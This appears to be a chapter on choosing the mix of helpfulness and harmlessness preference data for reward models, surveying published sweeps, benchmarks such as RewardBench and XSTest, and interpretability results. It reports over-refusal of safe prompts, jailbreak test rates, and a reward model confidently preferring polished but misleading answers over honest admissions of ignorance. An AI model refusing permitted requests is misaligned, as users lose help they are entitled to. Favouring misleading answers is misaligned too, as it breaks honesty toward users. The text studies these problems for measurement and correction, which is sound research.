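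Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than another. Suppose one answer is 3 points better than a refusal for helpfulness and 1 point worse for harmlessness, while another is 1 point better and 3 points worse. If the two criteria are weighted equally, the first answer is better than refusing and the second is worse. But both win every helpfulness comparison against the refusal and lose every harmlessness comparison, so the labels cannot distinguish them, whatever the share of harmlessness comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone.

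Ratings of how strongly annotators prefer an answer can restore some of this information. Meta collected such ratings and changed its loss to require a larger score gap when the preference was stronger. *Llama 2* reports that this made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs where the answers differed clearly.

### The experiment on the HH data

Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained on the original HH labels and found that the criterion was barely hidden. The models scored answers according to the type of prompt. This result resembles the calculation with a highly reliable clue.

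To hide the criterion properly, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, so some red-team prompts now had helpfulness labels and some ordinary requests had harmlessness labels. They trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe answer and one harmful one.

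| Labels used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, about half each | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixed reward model scored the harmful answer higher about a quarter of the time, about midway between the rates for the two single-objective models, and kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness. The researchers conclude that combining two objectives in one reward model is one cause of jailbreaks. This applies most directly to their relabelled data, where the prompt no longer shows which criterion to use. A model trained on the original labels might do better on jailbreaks that look harmful, but would have the same difficulty with those that look innocent.

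They also trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores, so that a wide range can reveal disagreement between the criteria. In one version, the prompt and answer explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the two were combined. The model was not told that the combined labels followed two criteria, but the effect of this missing context was still measurable.

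A developer can be cautious by judging each answer on a score near the bottom of this range. With another version of the method, this reduced the rate of preferring harmful answers to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary mixed model's. The ratio of labels was the same in both cases.

### When the prompt determines the criterion

The original HH data avoid most contradictions between labels because the criterion is tied to the type of prompt. But this creates confounding, because a worker's task affects both the prompt they write and how they judge the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) analyse this problem in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* using causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations.

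As a result, the data contain helpfulness comparisons only for ordinary requests and harmlessness comparisons only for red-team prompts. Changing the share makes one of these groups larger, but it doesn't add helpfulness comparisons for red-team prompts or harmlessness comparisons for ordinary requests. Collecting more data in the same way wouldn't add them either.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how this affects reward models that are given the criterion to apply. They used the relabelled HH data to build training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with equal numbers for each criterion, and varied how often the criterion matched the type of prompt. They compared a basic model, a model with a separate output for each criterion, and an "adversarial" model, which also learned to discard information that reveals the type of prompt.

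| Criterion matches prompt type in training | Basic model, mismatched test pairs | Adversarial model, mismatched test pairs | Adversarial model, matched test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% | 68.4% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% | 66.3% |

When the criterion always matched the prompt, as in the original data, all three models did little better than chance on mismatched pairs. The adversarial design began to help only once a tenth of the training comparisons were mismatched, and its accuracy on matched pairs stayed the same. GPT-3.5 supplied the mismatched labels, which may be harder to predict than human ones. But this can explain only a small part of the lower accuracy on mismatched pairs, because the adversarial model's accuracy on matched and mismatched pairs differed by less than three points when the training data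 were evenly mixed.

These results suggest that a team should have some of its pairs labelled by the other criterion, or collect both labels for every pair, as Safe RLHF did. The extra labels are most useful when the model is given the criterion behind each one. In a mixed reward model with a single score, they would reintroduce the contradictions found in Siththaranjan and colleagues' relabelled data, and the share would again help determine which answer scores higher.

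## Setting the share in a single reward model

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on eleven mixtures of the HH data, raising the share of harmlessness comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Their results give a rough idea of which shares to avoid. The developers of several later reward models have published the shares they chose, which range from about 1% to 90%, but not the scores of the mixes they rejected.

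### Anthropic's sweep

Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, roughly the number of harmlessness comparisons Anthropic had for training. If the totals had varied, one mixture might have beaten another simply because it was larger. The researchers repeated the test with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and measured accuracy separately on held-out helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

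The worst results came from reward models trained on only one kind of comparison, which scored far below 50% on the other kind, worse than guessing. A model trained only on helpfulness gives a higher score to the reply that does more for the user, and on a red-team prompt this is often the reply that workers marked as more harmful.

How far accuracy falls probably depends on the data. On the relabelled data of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the harmlessness-only model's accuracy on helpfulness fell no further than about chance.

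Between the extremes, the effect of the share depended heavily on model size. For the largest models, the average of the two accuracies rose steeply as soon as the data included both kinds of comparison, then stayed nearly level across the middle. For the smallest models, it rose more gradually to a distinct peak. Larger models are probably less sensitive to the share because they recognise harmful requests more reliably. Bai and colleagues published the accuracies only as curves and did not name a best share.

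Leaving out almost all comparisons of one kind is therefore the mistake to avoid with a large model. The choice between 40% and 60% mattered much less, at least on these tests. But the tests came from the same two sources as the training data, so they contain few prompts that look harmful but aren't.

Fixing the total also has a side effect. Each step toward harmlessness removes 4,200 helpfulness comparisons, so a fall in helpfulness accuracy could come from a conflict between the two kinds of label or simply from having less helpfulness data. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula that helps to separate these effects. For reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, they found:

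accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, halving the data lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, and cutting it to a tenth lowers it by about 3.5 points. Going from all helpfulness data to an even split should therefore lower helpfulness accuracy by about a point even if the two kinds of label never conflicted. Accuracy on each kind of comparison falls slowly as its data shrinks, which probably explains part of the plateau.

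### The loss-weight test

Because the sweep held the total number of comparisons fixed, it left out more than half of the helpfulness comparisons. In their other test, Bai and colleagues used all the data and changed the loss weight on harmlessness comparisons instead.

Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4 points in the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5 points in the 52-billion-parameter one. (Bai and colleagues describe the "7.4%" both as a fall in accuracy and as a rise in the error rate, which is consistent if they mean percentage points.) Their formula gives a model of the smaller size a helpfulness accuracy of about 66%, which is 16 points better than guessing, so a loss of 7.4 points is nearly half of that lead.

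Average accuracy was higher at a weight of 2 or 3 than at 1. If the researchers summed the losses, those weights give effective shares near one half, and the result agrees with the sweep, where middle shares also did well. But an average that counts both accuracies equally will tend to favour a balanced mix. The higher average shows only that any loss in accuracy on helpfulness was smaller than the gain on harmlessness. A team whose users almost never make harmful requests might reasonably be unwilling to accept such a loss for that gain.

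### Mixing in other kinds of comparison

Bai and colleagues tested whether combining any two kinds of comparison lowers accuracy on both. They took a public data set in which people had compared summaries of the same text and rewrote each item as a chat in which the user asks for a summary. They then trained reward models on the HH data, on the summary comparisons, and on both. Large models trained on both did as well on each test as models trained for that test alone.

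Summaries probably cause no trouble because no comparison in the HH data favors a bad summary. Similarly, Meta trained its reward models for Llama 2-Chat on its own comparisons plus public data sets covering summaries, forum answers and other material. *Llama 2* reports no sign that the public data made the reward models worse.

Even when additions of this kind do no damage, they lower the harmlessness share because they count in the total. Adding all 176,625 comparisons from the summary data set to the 140,000 from the first two stages of the HH data would cut the share from 31% to 14%. The reward model's scores for refusals might hardly change, since few summaries involve one. In that case, a team wouldn't need to collect more red-team data to get back to 31%.

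It would be more informative to report harmlessness comparisons both as a fraction of all comparisons and as a fraction of the harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons alone, leaving out specialised skills such as summarizing.

### Meta's two recipes

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, but gave each some of the other kind of data. For the safety model, it combined all its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons with helpfulness data in a ratio of 90 to 10.

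The 10% of helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe, which made up nearly half of Meta's safety comparisons. Suppose a user asks what to do after taking too many painkillers. One answer says to call poison control at once and explains what information to have ready, and the other only expresses concern. Both are safe, so the choice depends on which one helps more, and helpfulness comparisons teach the model to judge that. The helpfulness data may also have prevented the reversal seen in Anthropic's sweep, since the safety model stayed above chance on helpfulness tests.

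Meta's description of the data mix for the helpfulness model is less clear. Meta used all its helpfulness comparisons together with "an equal parts of the remaining data", which it sampled from its safety comparisons and the public data sets. This could mean that the added data equalled the helpfulness data in size, making up half of the total, or that the safety and public samples equalled each other, which leaves their combined size unknown. If both are true, Meta's safety comparisons made up about a quarter of the training data. If all three sources were the same size, the safety share was a third.

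Meta says it chose both mixes after extensive experimentation, but it gives no accuracies for the alternatives. We therefore can't tell whether 90/10 was clearly better than, say, 80/20 or whether several mixes did about equally well. Anyone copying the recipe would have to try more than one mix.

### Choosing which safety pairs to add

By contrast, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, started with data mostly about mathematics, coding and general requests, and had to decide how much safety data to add.

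They took their safety pairs from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and benign prompts, most of which come with several refusals and several compliant answers. Each pair contained one refusal and one compliant answer. They marked the refusal as preferred for harmful prompts and the compliant answer as preferred for benign ones, so the safety data included cases in which refusing was a mistake.

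The researchers first trained an early reward model on only their other data and tested it on the straightforward pairs. It ranked most of them correctly, so they left them out of the training data. They then trained on all the adversarial pairs, whose prompts are deliberately challenging versions of harmful and benign requests. On an internal validation set, the reward model lost more general accuracy than it gained in safety.

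In the final version, the team kept only the adversarial pairs that the earlier reward model had ranked correctly. Safety scores still improved, and general accuracy hardly changed. The finished data set has 81,973 pairs, of which 6,709, or about 8%, come from WildGuardMix.

The filter changed the content of the safety data as well as the amount, so the improvement does not by itself show that less safety data is better. Some of the pairs it removed may have had wrong labels, and others may have been correct but difficult. The researchers do not report a test with a random selection of the same size, which would have shown whether the improvement came from having fewer pairs or different ones.

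If a reward model wrongly gives a refusal the higher score on the photography question, the filter discards the comparison that could correct the error. A team using such a filter should probably have someone read a sample of the rejected pairs before discarding them.

A year later, many of the same researchers chose their data almost the other way round. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million public pairs and trained eight reward models on a curated set of 26 million. During the first stage, they repeatedly tested the current reward model on pairs that people had checked, and then looked for new pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. The number they retrieved for each checked pair depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the correct label:

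- if p was 0.5 or less, eight similar pairs
- if p was above 0.5, 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up

A pair that the model ranked correctly with 90% confidence added only one new pair, while one it ranked incorrectly added eight. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. In a larger second stage, the team had language models re-evaluate any pair whose label conflicted with the reward model's ranking.

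With this method, nobody has to fix a harmlessness share in advance. If the reward model makes many safety mistakes, the next round adds more safety data, provided the checked pairs include enough safety cases to reveal the mistakes. The method also depends on good labels, because a search for difficult pairs will find many mislabelled ones too.

The results suggest that better data can improve both objectives at once. On RMB, a benchmark that tests helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the researchers' 2024 reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 60.5% for helpfulness and 56.8% for harmlessness at picking the best of several answers. Their 2025 model, built on the same base, scored 82.3% and 82.8%. More data was not enough by itself. In an earlier trial, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the first model, which the team had trained on a small set.

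These gains can't be linked to a particular harmlessness share, because the published breakdown of the data by task has no safety category. It lists information seeking at 40%, coding at 33% and several smaller categories, and harmful requests could be in any of them.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is similarly incomplete. It lists three sources for the reward model's data: HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences; votes from a public site where people compare chatbots; and a synthetic safety set. It doesn't give their proportions. Unlike the reward models described so far, NVIDIA's writes an analysis of both answers before scoring them and is trained with reinforcement learning. So even an exact share would be hard to apply to a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

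### A share of one percent

The lowest published share in this group comes from OpenAI. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) proposed scoring answers with explicit rules and compared this with ordinary human safety labels. For the human labels, annotators rated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts on a scale of 1 to 7, and the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons. These comparisons made up about 1% of the reward model's data.

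That was enough to make the policy very cautious. In a human evaluation, the policy trained without any safety data avoided unsafe content in 93.6% of its answers and complied with 98.1% of the requests it should have accepted. The policy trained with the human safety data avoided unsafe content in all of its answers but complied with only 84.7% of acceptable requests.

Such a small share of safety data could have a large effect because OpenAI's helpfulness comparisons contained no prompts asking for potentially unsafe content. The safety data therefore provided nearly all the guidance on how to score answers to such prompts. The researchers also added safety examples to the demonstrations used to train the policy, where they made up about 3%, so some of the extra refusals may come from those examples rather than from the reward model.

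Reducing the amount of safety data further did not solve the problem. In a test with a smaller policy, Mu and colleagues kept only 518 of the human-rated answers, about a fiftieth of the original number. The policy then produced slightly more unsafe content and refused slightly more acceptable requests than with the full human data. The researchers suspect that so few examples were not enough to teach the reward model the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer.

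Cutting the harmlessness share also removes examples of sensitive requests that deserve an answer, if the safety data include them. This matters for a team whose assistant refuses too often, because cutting that share is the natural response.

### Published shares compared

| Reward model | Harmlessness share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, first two stages | 31% | 44,000 of 140,000 comparisons |
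| Bai and colleagues, all three stages | 27% | 44,000 of 162,000 comparisons |
| *Llama 2*, safety model | About 90% | Meta's safety and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons |
| *Llama 2*, helpfulness model | Unclear, perhaps 25–33% | Depends on how one reads the recipe |
| Mu and colleagues, human-label version | About 1% | Comparisons on safety-related prompts, including some that deserve an answer |
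| Liu and colleagues (2024) | At most 8% | 6,709 of 81,973 pairs, including benign prompts where the compliant answer wins |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | Not given | 26 million pairs with no safety category |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Not given | Three named sources without proportions |

The models in the table were built for different purposes, so it would be a mistake to average their shares or pick the share of whichever performed best. Meta's safety model was meant to work beside a helpfulness model, so its 90% share is little evidence of what a mixed reward model needs.

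The percentages also correspond to very different amounts of data. One percent of 26 million pairs would be 260,000 comparisons, more than the whole HH data set, while 30% in Anthropic's sweep was only 12,600. A reward model needs enough examples to learn where refusals are appropriate, and a percentage doesn't show whether it has them.

The datasets also differ in what their pairs train the reward model to prefer. Nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons concern which reply is less harmful, while the Skywork and OpenAI safety data include requests for which refusing is wrong. Raising the share of data like Anthropic's will usually make the reward model favour refusals more. Adding data like Skywork's or OpenAI's could shift it towards either refusals or answers, depending on how many of the prompts are harmful.

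The sweep showed that model size also matters, but parameter counts from 2022 are a poor guide to how sensitive a current model is to the share. On the RMB tests, the smallest Skywork model from 2025, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 68.4% for helpfulness and 69.1% for harmlessness, while the 2024 model with 27 billion parameters scored 63.1% and 59.9%. A small model today may have much better pretraining and cleaner labels, and no published curve shows the range of shares over which its accuracy stays nearly flat.

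The training method can change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness even when the data stays the same. Liu and colleagues kept their 2024 data fixed and tried eight loss functions on the 27-billion-parameter model. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the model scored 95.8% on ordinary chat and 92.0% on safety in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. With a cross-entropy loss, which trains the model to give preferred answers high scores and rejected answers low scores in absolute terms, its chat score fell to 74.9% and its safety score rose to 94.0%.

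### Running a small sweep

A team can't simply copy a published share, so it has to test a few shares on its own data and base model. A small version of Anthropic's experiment is enough to find the range worth considering. Suppose a team has 60,000 helpfulness comparisons and 12,000 harmlessness comparisons for training.

The team should first set aside test data for both helpfulness and harmlessness, splitting by conversation so that turns from one chat don't end up in both the training and test sets. A third test set of borderline prompts is worth adding, because the other two may miss the errors that users notice. Each test set needs to be reasonably large. With 1,000 comparisons and an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is almost three percentage points, so a one-point difference between two mixtures may be due to chance.

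The team next chooses the total number of comparisons, which can't exceed 12,000 if one mixture is to contain only harmlessness comparisons. It might train on harmlessness shares of 0%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, with the same base model and settings each time. It helps to shuffle each kind of comparison once and always draw from the top of the list, so that neighbouring mixtures share most of their data. Training one mixture three times with different random seeds shows how much the scores vary by chance.

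Training on each kind of comparison alone is worth the extra runs, even though nobody would use the resulting models, because it shows how strongly the two kinds conflict. If the helpfulness-only model does badly on harmlessness, as it did for Anthropic, the share needs to be chosen carefully. If it does well, the conflict may be mild, or the data may contain an error. For example, if someone forgot to reverse the labels from Anthropic's red-teamers, a helpfulness-only model would agree with those labels surprisingly often.

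These invented results show how the choice might work:

| Harmlessness share | Helpfulness accuracy | Harmlessness accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 35% | 53% |
| 10% | 71% | 66% | 68.5% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 69% | 71% | 70% |
| 70% | 68% | 72% | 70% |
| 90% | 62% | 73% | 67.5% |
| 100% | 36% | 73% | 54.5% |

The average is the same at 30%, 50% and 70%, so the team needs the separate scores to choose between them. If the team accepts a loss of up to three points from the best score on each test, the plateau runs from 30% to 70%, and the best choice within it depends on which errors do more harm. A homework assistant that already has a separate filter for dangerous requests might use 30%. A service that advises people in crisis might go higher, if tests on borderline prompts show that it still answers sensitive questions.

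The last step is to return to the full data, because the sweep puts uneven mixtures at a disadvantage. Its 10% run had only 1,200 harmlessness comparisons. The full data set has a 17% share but contains all 12,000, so a model trained on it may do much better on harmlessness than the table suggests. To reach an effective share of 30% without discarding data, the team can give each harmlessness comparison a weight of about 2.1, if it sums the losses. For 50%, the weight is 5. Three full-size runs, with weights of 1, 2.1 and 5, would show whether the plateau remains. If all three score about the same, the unweighted mix is the sensible choice, since a higher weight also magnifies any labelling errors in the harmlessness data.

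## Testing whether a reward model leans toward refusal or compliance

A reward model that scores every refusal above every answer makes no mistakes on harmful requests. It makes mistakes only on harmless ones, so it can score well on a safety test made up mostly of harmful requests. A useful test needs to include both kinds of request and report accuracy separately for each.

### What a single safety score hides

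*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) became the most widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model gets the item right if it scores the better answer higher. Random guessing would get half the items right.

The benchmark's Safety section has 740 items. In 490 of them, the request is harmful and the better answer is a refusal. In the other 250, the request only sounds harmful and the better answer complies. The Safety score averages over all the items, so a reward model that couldn't distinguish the two kinds of request would score 66% if it always favoured refusals and 34% if it always favoured compliance.

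Real models differ in the same way. The last two columns below cover only the prompts from XSTest, which supplied the 250 safe requests and 154 of the harmful ones.

| Model | Safety score | Harmful prompts, refusal scored higher | Safe prompts, answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (Llama 3, 8B) | 92.2% | 100.0% | 87.2% |
| Tülu 2 (70B) | 83.9% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| StableLM 2 (12B) | 82.6% | 91.6% | 56.8% |
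| Qwen 1.5 (14B) | 76.3% | 80.5% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM (13B) | 54.3% | 66.2% | 94.8% |

Tülu 2 and StableLM 2 are only 1.3 points apart on the Safety score, but on safe prompts Tülu 2 is right 90% of the time and StableLM 2 only 57%, which is not much better than guessing.

Both are chat models trained with direct preference optimization, so they have no scoring layer. The benchmark instead computes a score from how much training changed the probability of each answer. The model under test is also the assistant, so any lean toward refusal or compliance is likely to reach users with no further training in between.

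The Zephyr chat models show why the separate accuracies matter when adjusting a data mix. According to Lambert and colleagues, the alpha and beta versions differ only in how the developers filtered their preference data, yet alpha scored 74.3% on Safety and beta 61.0%. The researchers attribute the gap to the removal of refusals from the data. The overall scores don't show whether alpha did better on harmful requests, safe ones or both.

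### Matching safe prompts with unsafe ones

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten ways in which a harmless question can resemble a harmful one. Some use a word with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others have a harmless target ("What's the best way to gut a fish?") or a harmless setting, as in a question about building a weapon in the game Minecraft.

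They then wrote 200 unsafe counterparts by changing the safe prompts as little as possible, so that killing a Python process became killing a person. Without these, a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score. The close match also makes the test harder to pass by relying on keywords, because a reward model that favours refusal whenever a prompt contains "kill" will get the safe prompt wrong.

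Separate results for each of the ten types are useful because a model can have trouble with only one or two of them. In 2023, GPT-4 fully refused about half of the questions about fictional characters' private details and very few of the other prompts. With 25 prompts per type, each prompt counts for four percentage points, so only large differences are meaningful.

XSTest was designed for testing assistants, so it contains only prompts. Testing a reward model also requires answers to compare. *RM-Bench* (2024) takes safe prompts from XSTest and pairs a detailed answer with a refusal. For harmful prompts, it gets the bad answers from a version of Llama 3.1 without safety restrictions. It keeps the two groups separate, as "should respond" and "should refuse", which makes it easy to see whether a reward model leans toward refusal or compliance.

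*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is less useful for this purpose. It uses 450 safety prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with. Each prompt comes with one noncompliant answer and three compliant ones, and the reward model has to score the noncompliant one highest. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, which leaves more room to tell good models apart.

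This design implies that the noncompliant answer is always correct. If so, a reward model that favoured every refusal could score 100%, and even an excellent Safety result would not show whether a model over-refuses. The best models in the published results score about 97%.

### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova ran the most detailed test of how the two kinds of comparison affect a reward model. They started from six language models: three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. They trained three reward models from each, one on the helpfulness half of the HH data, one on the harmlessness half and one on both. Repeating this with three random seeds gave 54 reward models, which they tested on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

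The table shows their average results on the XSTest prompts in RewardBench. The last column shows their average across the five parts of RewardBench's Safety section, weighted by the number of prompts in each part.

| Training data | Harmful prompts | Safe prompts | Average of the two | All 740 Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% | 52.2% | 65.1% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% | 51.4% | 37.9% |
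| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% | 75.0% | 62.6% |

Both single-objective models score close to the 50% expected from guessing when the two kinds of prompt are weighted equally. Each has learned which type of answer is usually preferred in its training data, and it favors that type for nearly every request. Only the mixed models distinguish harmful requests from safe ones to a useful degree.

The last column gives a different ranking. Harmful prompts make up two thirds of the Safety section, so the harmlessness-only models come out slightly ahead of the mixed ones. The difference is much larger on RewardBench 2, where the harmlessness-only models score 70%, the mixed ones 33% and the helpfulness-only ones 11%. A team that picked its reward model by either of these scores would choose one that favours refusal for 94% of safe but alarming requests.

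The mixed models also lean toward refusal on XSTest, even though harmlessness comparisons probably make up only about 27% of their training data. They score the refusal higher for 36% of safe prompts and the harmful answer higher for 14% of harmful prompts. A low overall share of harmlessness comparisons does little to weaken a strong clue such as the word "kill".

The same models often favour compliance on other harmful requests. They scored the refusal higher for 87% of the offensive requests in RewardBench, but for only 42% of the dangerous ones and 31% of those from a set called Do Not Answer. These sets differ in both their prompts and their answers, so the reason for the gap is unclear. But a team that tested only on XSTest would conclude that its reward model was too cautious, and might reduce the share of harmlessness comparisons in the training data even though the model already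 favours many dangerous answers.

### Telling a lean from confusion

Two faults can make a reward model score refusals too highly on safe prompts. It may separate harmful requests from safe ones quite well but give every refusal too many points, or it may be unable to separate them. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these faults, but a team can do so by calculating the gap for each prompt, which is the refusal's score minus the answer's score.

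In an invented example, five harmful requests have gaps (the refusal's score minus the compliant response's score) of 3.0, 2.6, 2.1, 1.8 and 1.5, and five safe ones have gaps of 1.0, 0.7, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.9. The reward model gets all the harmful requests right but only two of the safe ones. Every harmful request has a larger gap than every safe one, so subtracting 1.2 from the score of each refusal would correct all three errors and cause no new ones.

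If a safe request had a gap of 2.8 and a harmful one a gap of 0.4, no single shift applied to both gaps could correct them. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, changing the harmlessness share moved the gaps for harmful-looking and safe-looking prompts in the same direction. Changing the share is therefore a reasonable way to correct an overall lean, but a poor way to fix an overlap between the gaps for safe and harmful prompts.

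The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the overlap as the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request has a larger gap than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 50% for a reward model that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of request and 100% for one that separates them perfectly. Adding a constant to every refusal's score doesn't change the AUC.

### What the mixed models kept

To measure how much the mixed models had lost by learning both objectives, Tanwar and Atanasova defined behavioural retention. They took all the test items that at least one of the two single-objective models got right, and counted how many of these the mixed model also got right:

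retention = (items that the mixed model and at least one single-objective model got right) / (items that at least one single-objective model got right)

The average was 0.62 on safety tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. Retention was high for ordinary chat (0.96 on one set) and for refusing offensive requests (0.87), but it was only 0.33 on Do Not Answer and about 0.24 on some sets of trick questions.

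Retention is a demanding standard because it compares the mixed model with an imaginary system that has both single-objective models and always uses the right one. On the harmful XSTest prompts, the harmlessness-only model is almost always right, so retention there (0.86) is nearly the same as the mixed model's accuracy. If all three models chose between two answers at random, retention would be about 0.5. The low averages indicate real losses on some tasks, but they don't mean that mixing the data destroyed 40% of what the separate models had learned.

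Each question in the LLMBar test pairs an answer that follows the instruction with another that often looks good but responds to a slightly different request. On the test's four adversarial sets, the harmlessness-only models were right 64–74% of the time, compared with 21–41% for the helpfulness-only models and 21–43% for the mixed models. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against misleading answers.

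The harmlessness-only models may do well on LLMBar's decoys because they give lower scores to full, eager answers, rather than because they are better at judging whether an answer follows the instructions. That would also explain their poor results on a part of RewardBench that pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. They scored the better answer higher only 18% of the time, compared with 87% for the helpfulness-only models. I would not expect adding red-team data to improve instruction following.

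### Where the two objectives meet inside the network

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause of these losses in the models' neurons, the units whose activations make up a network's internal state. For each single-objective model, they took the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on data for that model's objective. Neurons shared by the helpfulness and harmlessness sets made up about 50% of all neurons in either set, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

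They then set the activations of groups of neurons in the mixed models to zero and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons switched off | Safety tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| In the harmlessness set only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| In the helpfulness set only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

A 50% overlap makes the shared group about twice as large as either of the others, but that difference is too small to explain an effect eight times as large on safety tasks.

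They also used activation patching, copying activations from the single-objective models into the mixed one. A task scored +1 if activations from the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models changed accuracy in the same direction, and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On safety tasks, the average score was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for random neurons. The researchers conclude that the two objectives compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the average for shared neurons was only −0.04, so the evidence for competition comes mostly from the safety tasks.

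The XSTest results suggest that the shared neurons also help the mixed models tell harmful requests from safe ones. Switching them off lowered the average of the two XSTest accuracies from about 75% to 59%. Switching off the harmlessness-only neurons lowered accuracy by 5 points on harmful prompts and raised it by 6 on safe ones, which left the average almost unchanged and reduced the lean toward refusal.

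Some shared neurons may also have little to do with either objective. A neuron that is highly active on all text would be in both sets, and switching it off could harm almost any task. Competition between the objectives could plausibly cause the mixed models' errors, but these experiments don't rule out this simpler explanation.

### Whether the conflict fades in larger models

The largest model in this study has 1.7 billion parameters, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. In their 2022 sweep, Bai and colleagues found that the conflict between the two kinds of comparison shrinks as models grow, up to 52 billion parameters. The SmolLM2 results are consistent with this finding, at least on the HH data. The last column compares each mixed model's accuracy on held-out HH comparisons with the average for the two single-objective models of the same size.

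| SmolLM2 size | Harmful XSTest prompts | Safe XSTest prompts | Accuracy lost on HH data by mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 69.7% | 66.1% | 6.1 points |
| 360 million | 89.6% | 67.3% | 4.0 points |
| 1.7 billion | 98.1% | 68.1% | 1.0 point |

The GPT-2 models show no such trend, with losses of 4.8, 3.5 and 5.9 points from smallest to largest.

From the smallest SmolLM2 model to the largest, accuracy on XSTest rose by 28 points on harmful prompts but by only 2 on safe ones, so the largest model leans furthest toward refusal. Anthropic's test data contained few borderline prompts, and a sweep on such data could easily miss this. The pattern comes from three sizes in one model family and may not hold for today's much larger models, but it is a good reason not to assume that a bigger base model will fix over-refusal.

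Tanwar and Atanasova used the HH data in only one proportion, so their results can't show whether a different proportion would have reduced the lean. They also didn't train a policy against any of the reward models.

### Whether the score gaps are the right size

A reward model can rank answers correctly and still be over-confident or under-confident. To check this, Bai and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by score difference and compared the model's accuracy in each group with the accuracy predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula. If the model ranks about 80% of pairs correctly where the formula predicts 73%, its score differences are too small and it is under-confident.

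This test produced the earlier finding that Anthropic's mixed models were slightly under-confident. Tanwar and Atanasova found that their mixed models' scores clustered more tightly around zero, even for items the models ranked correctly, and they interpret this as weaker calibration. The clustering alone doesn't prove that, because a model that is right less often should have smaller score differences. Anthropic's test is better because it compares the models' confidence with their actual accuracy.

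Under-confidence matters once a policy trains on the scores, because halving every gap between scores has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. If the error is uniform, a team can correct it by multiplying all scores by a constant. This doesn't change any rankings, so a reward model that favoured refusals will still favour them.

A reward model can be well calibrated on average and still make confident mistakes. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's reward model chose the better answer 86% of the time, but three of its errors were very confident. In each, the better answer admitted ignorance and the worse one was thorough but misleading. For a prompt about how US presidential elections work, the reward model strongly favoured a polished explanation with subtle errors over a reply in which the assistant said it didn't know. Harmful prompts alone would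 not reveal this lean toward compliance, so a test should also include some requests that an honest assistant would decline.

### Different ways of refusing

All these tests compare a refusal with an answer, but an assistant has more than two options. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared five kinds of response:

- a direct refusal with no reason
- a refusal that explains why
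- a redirection to a safer topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details and doesn't mention that anything is missing
- full compliance

In one study, 480 people rated responses, ranging from direct refusal to full compliance, to questions like how to make fire without matches. Each person played a user with a benign reason for asking half of the questions and a malicious reason for asking the other half. On a seven-point satisfaction scale, direct refusals scored 3.5 points below full compliance, explained refusals and redirections about 2.7 points below, and partial compliance 1.4 points below.

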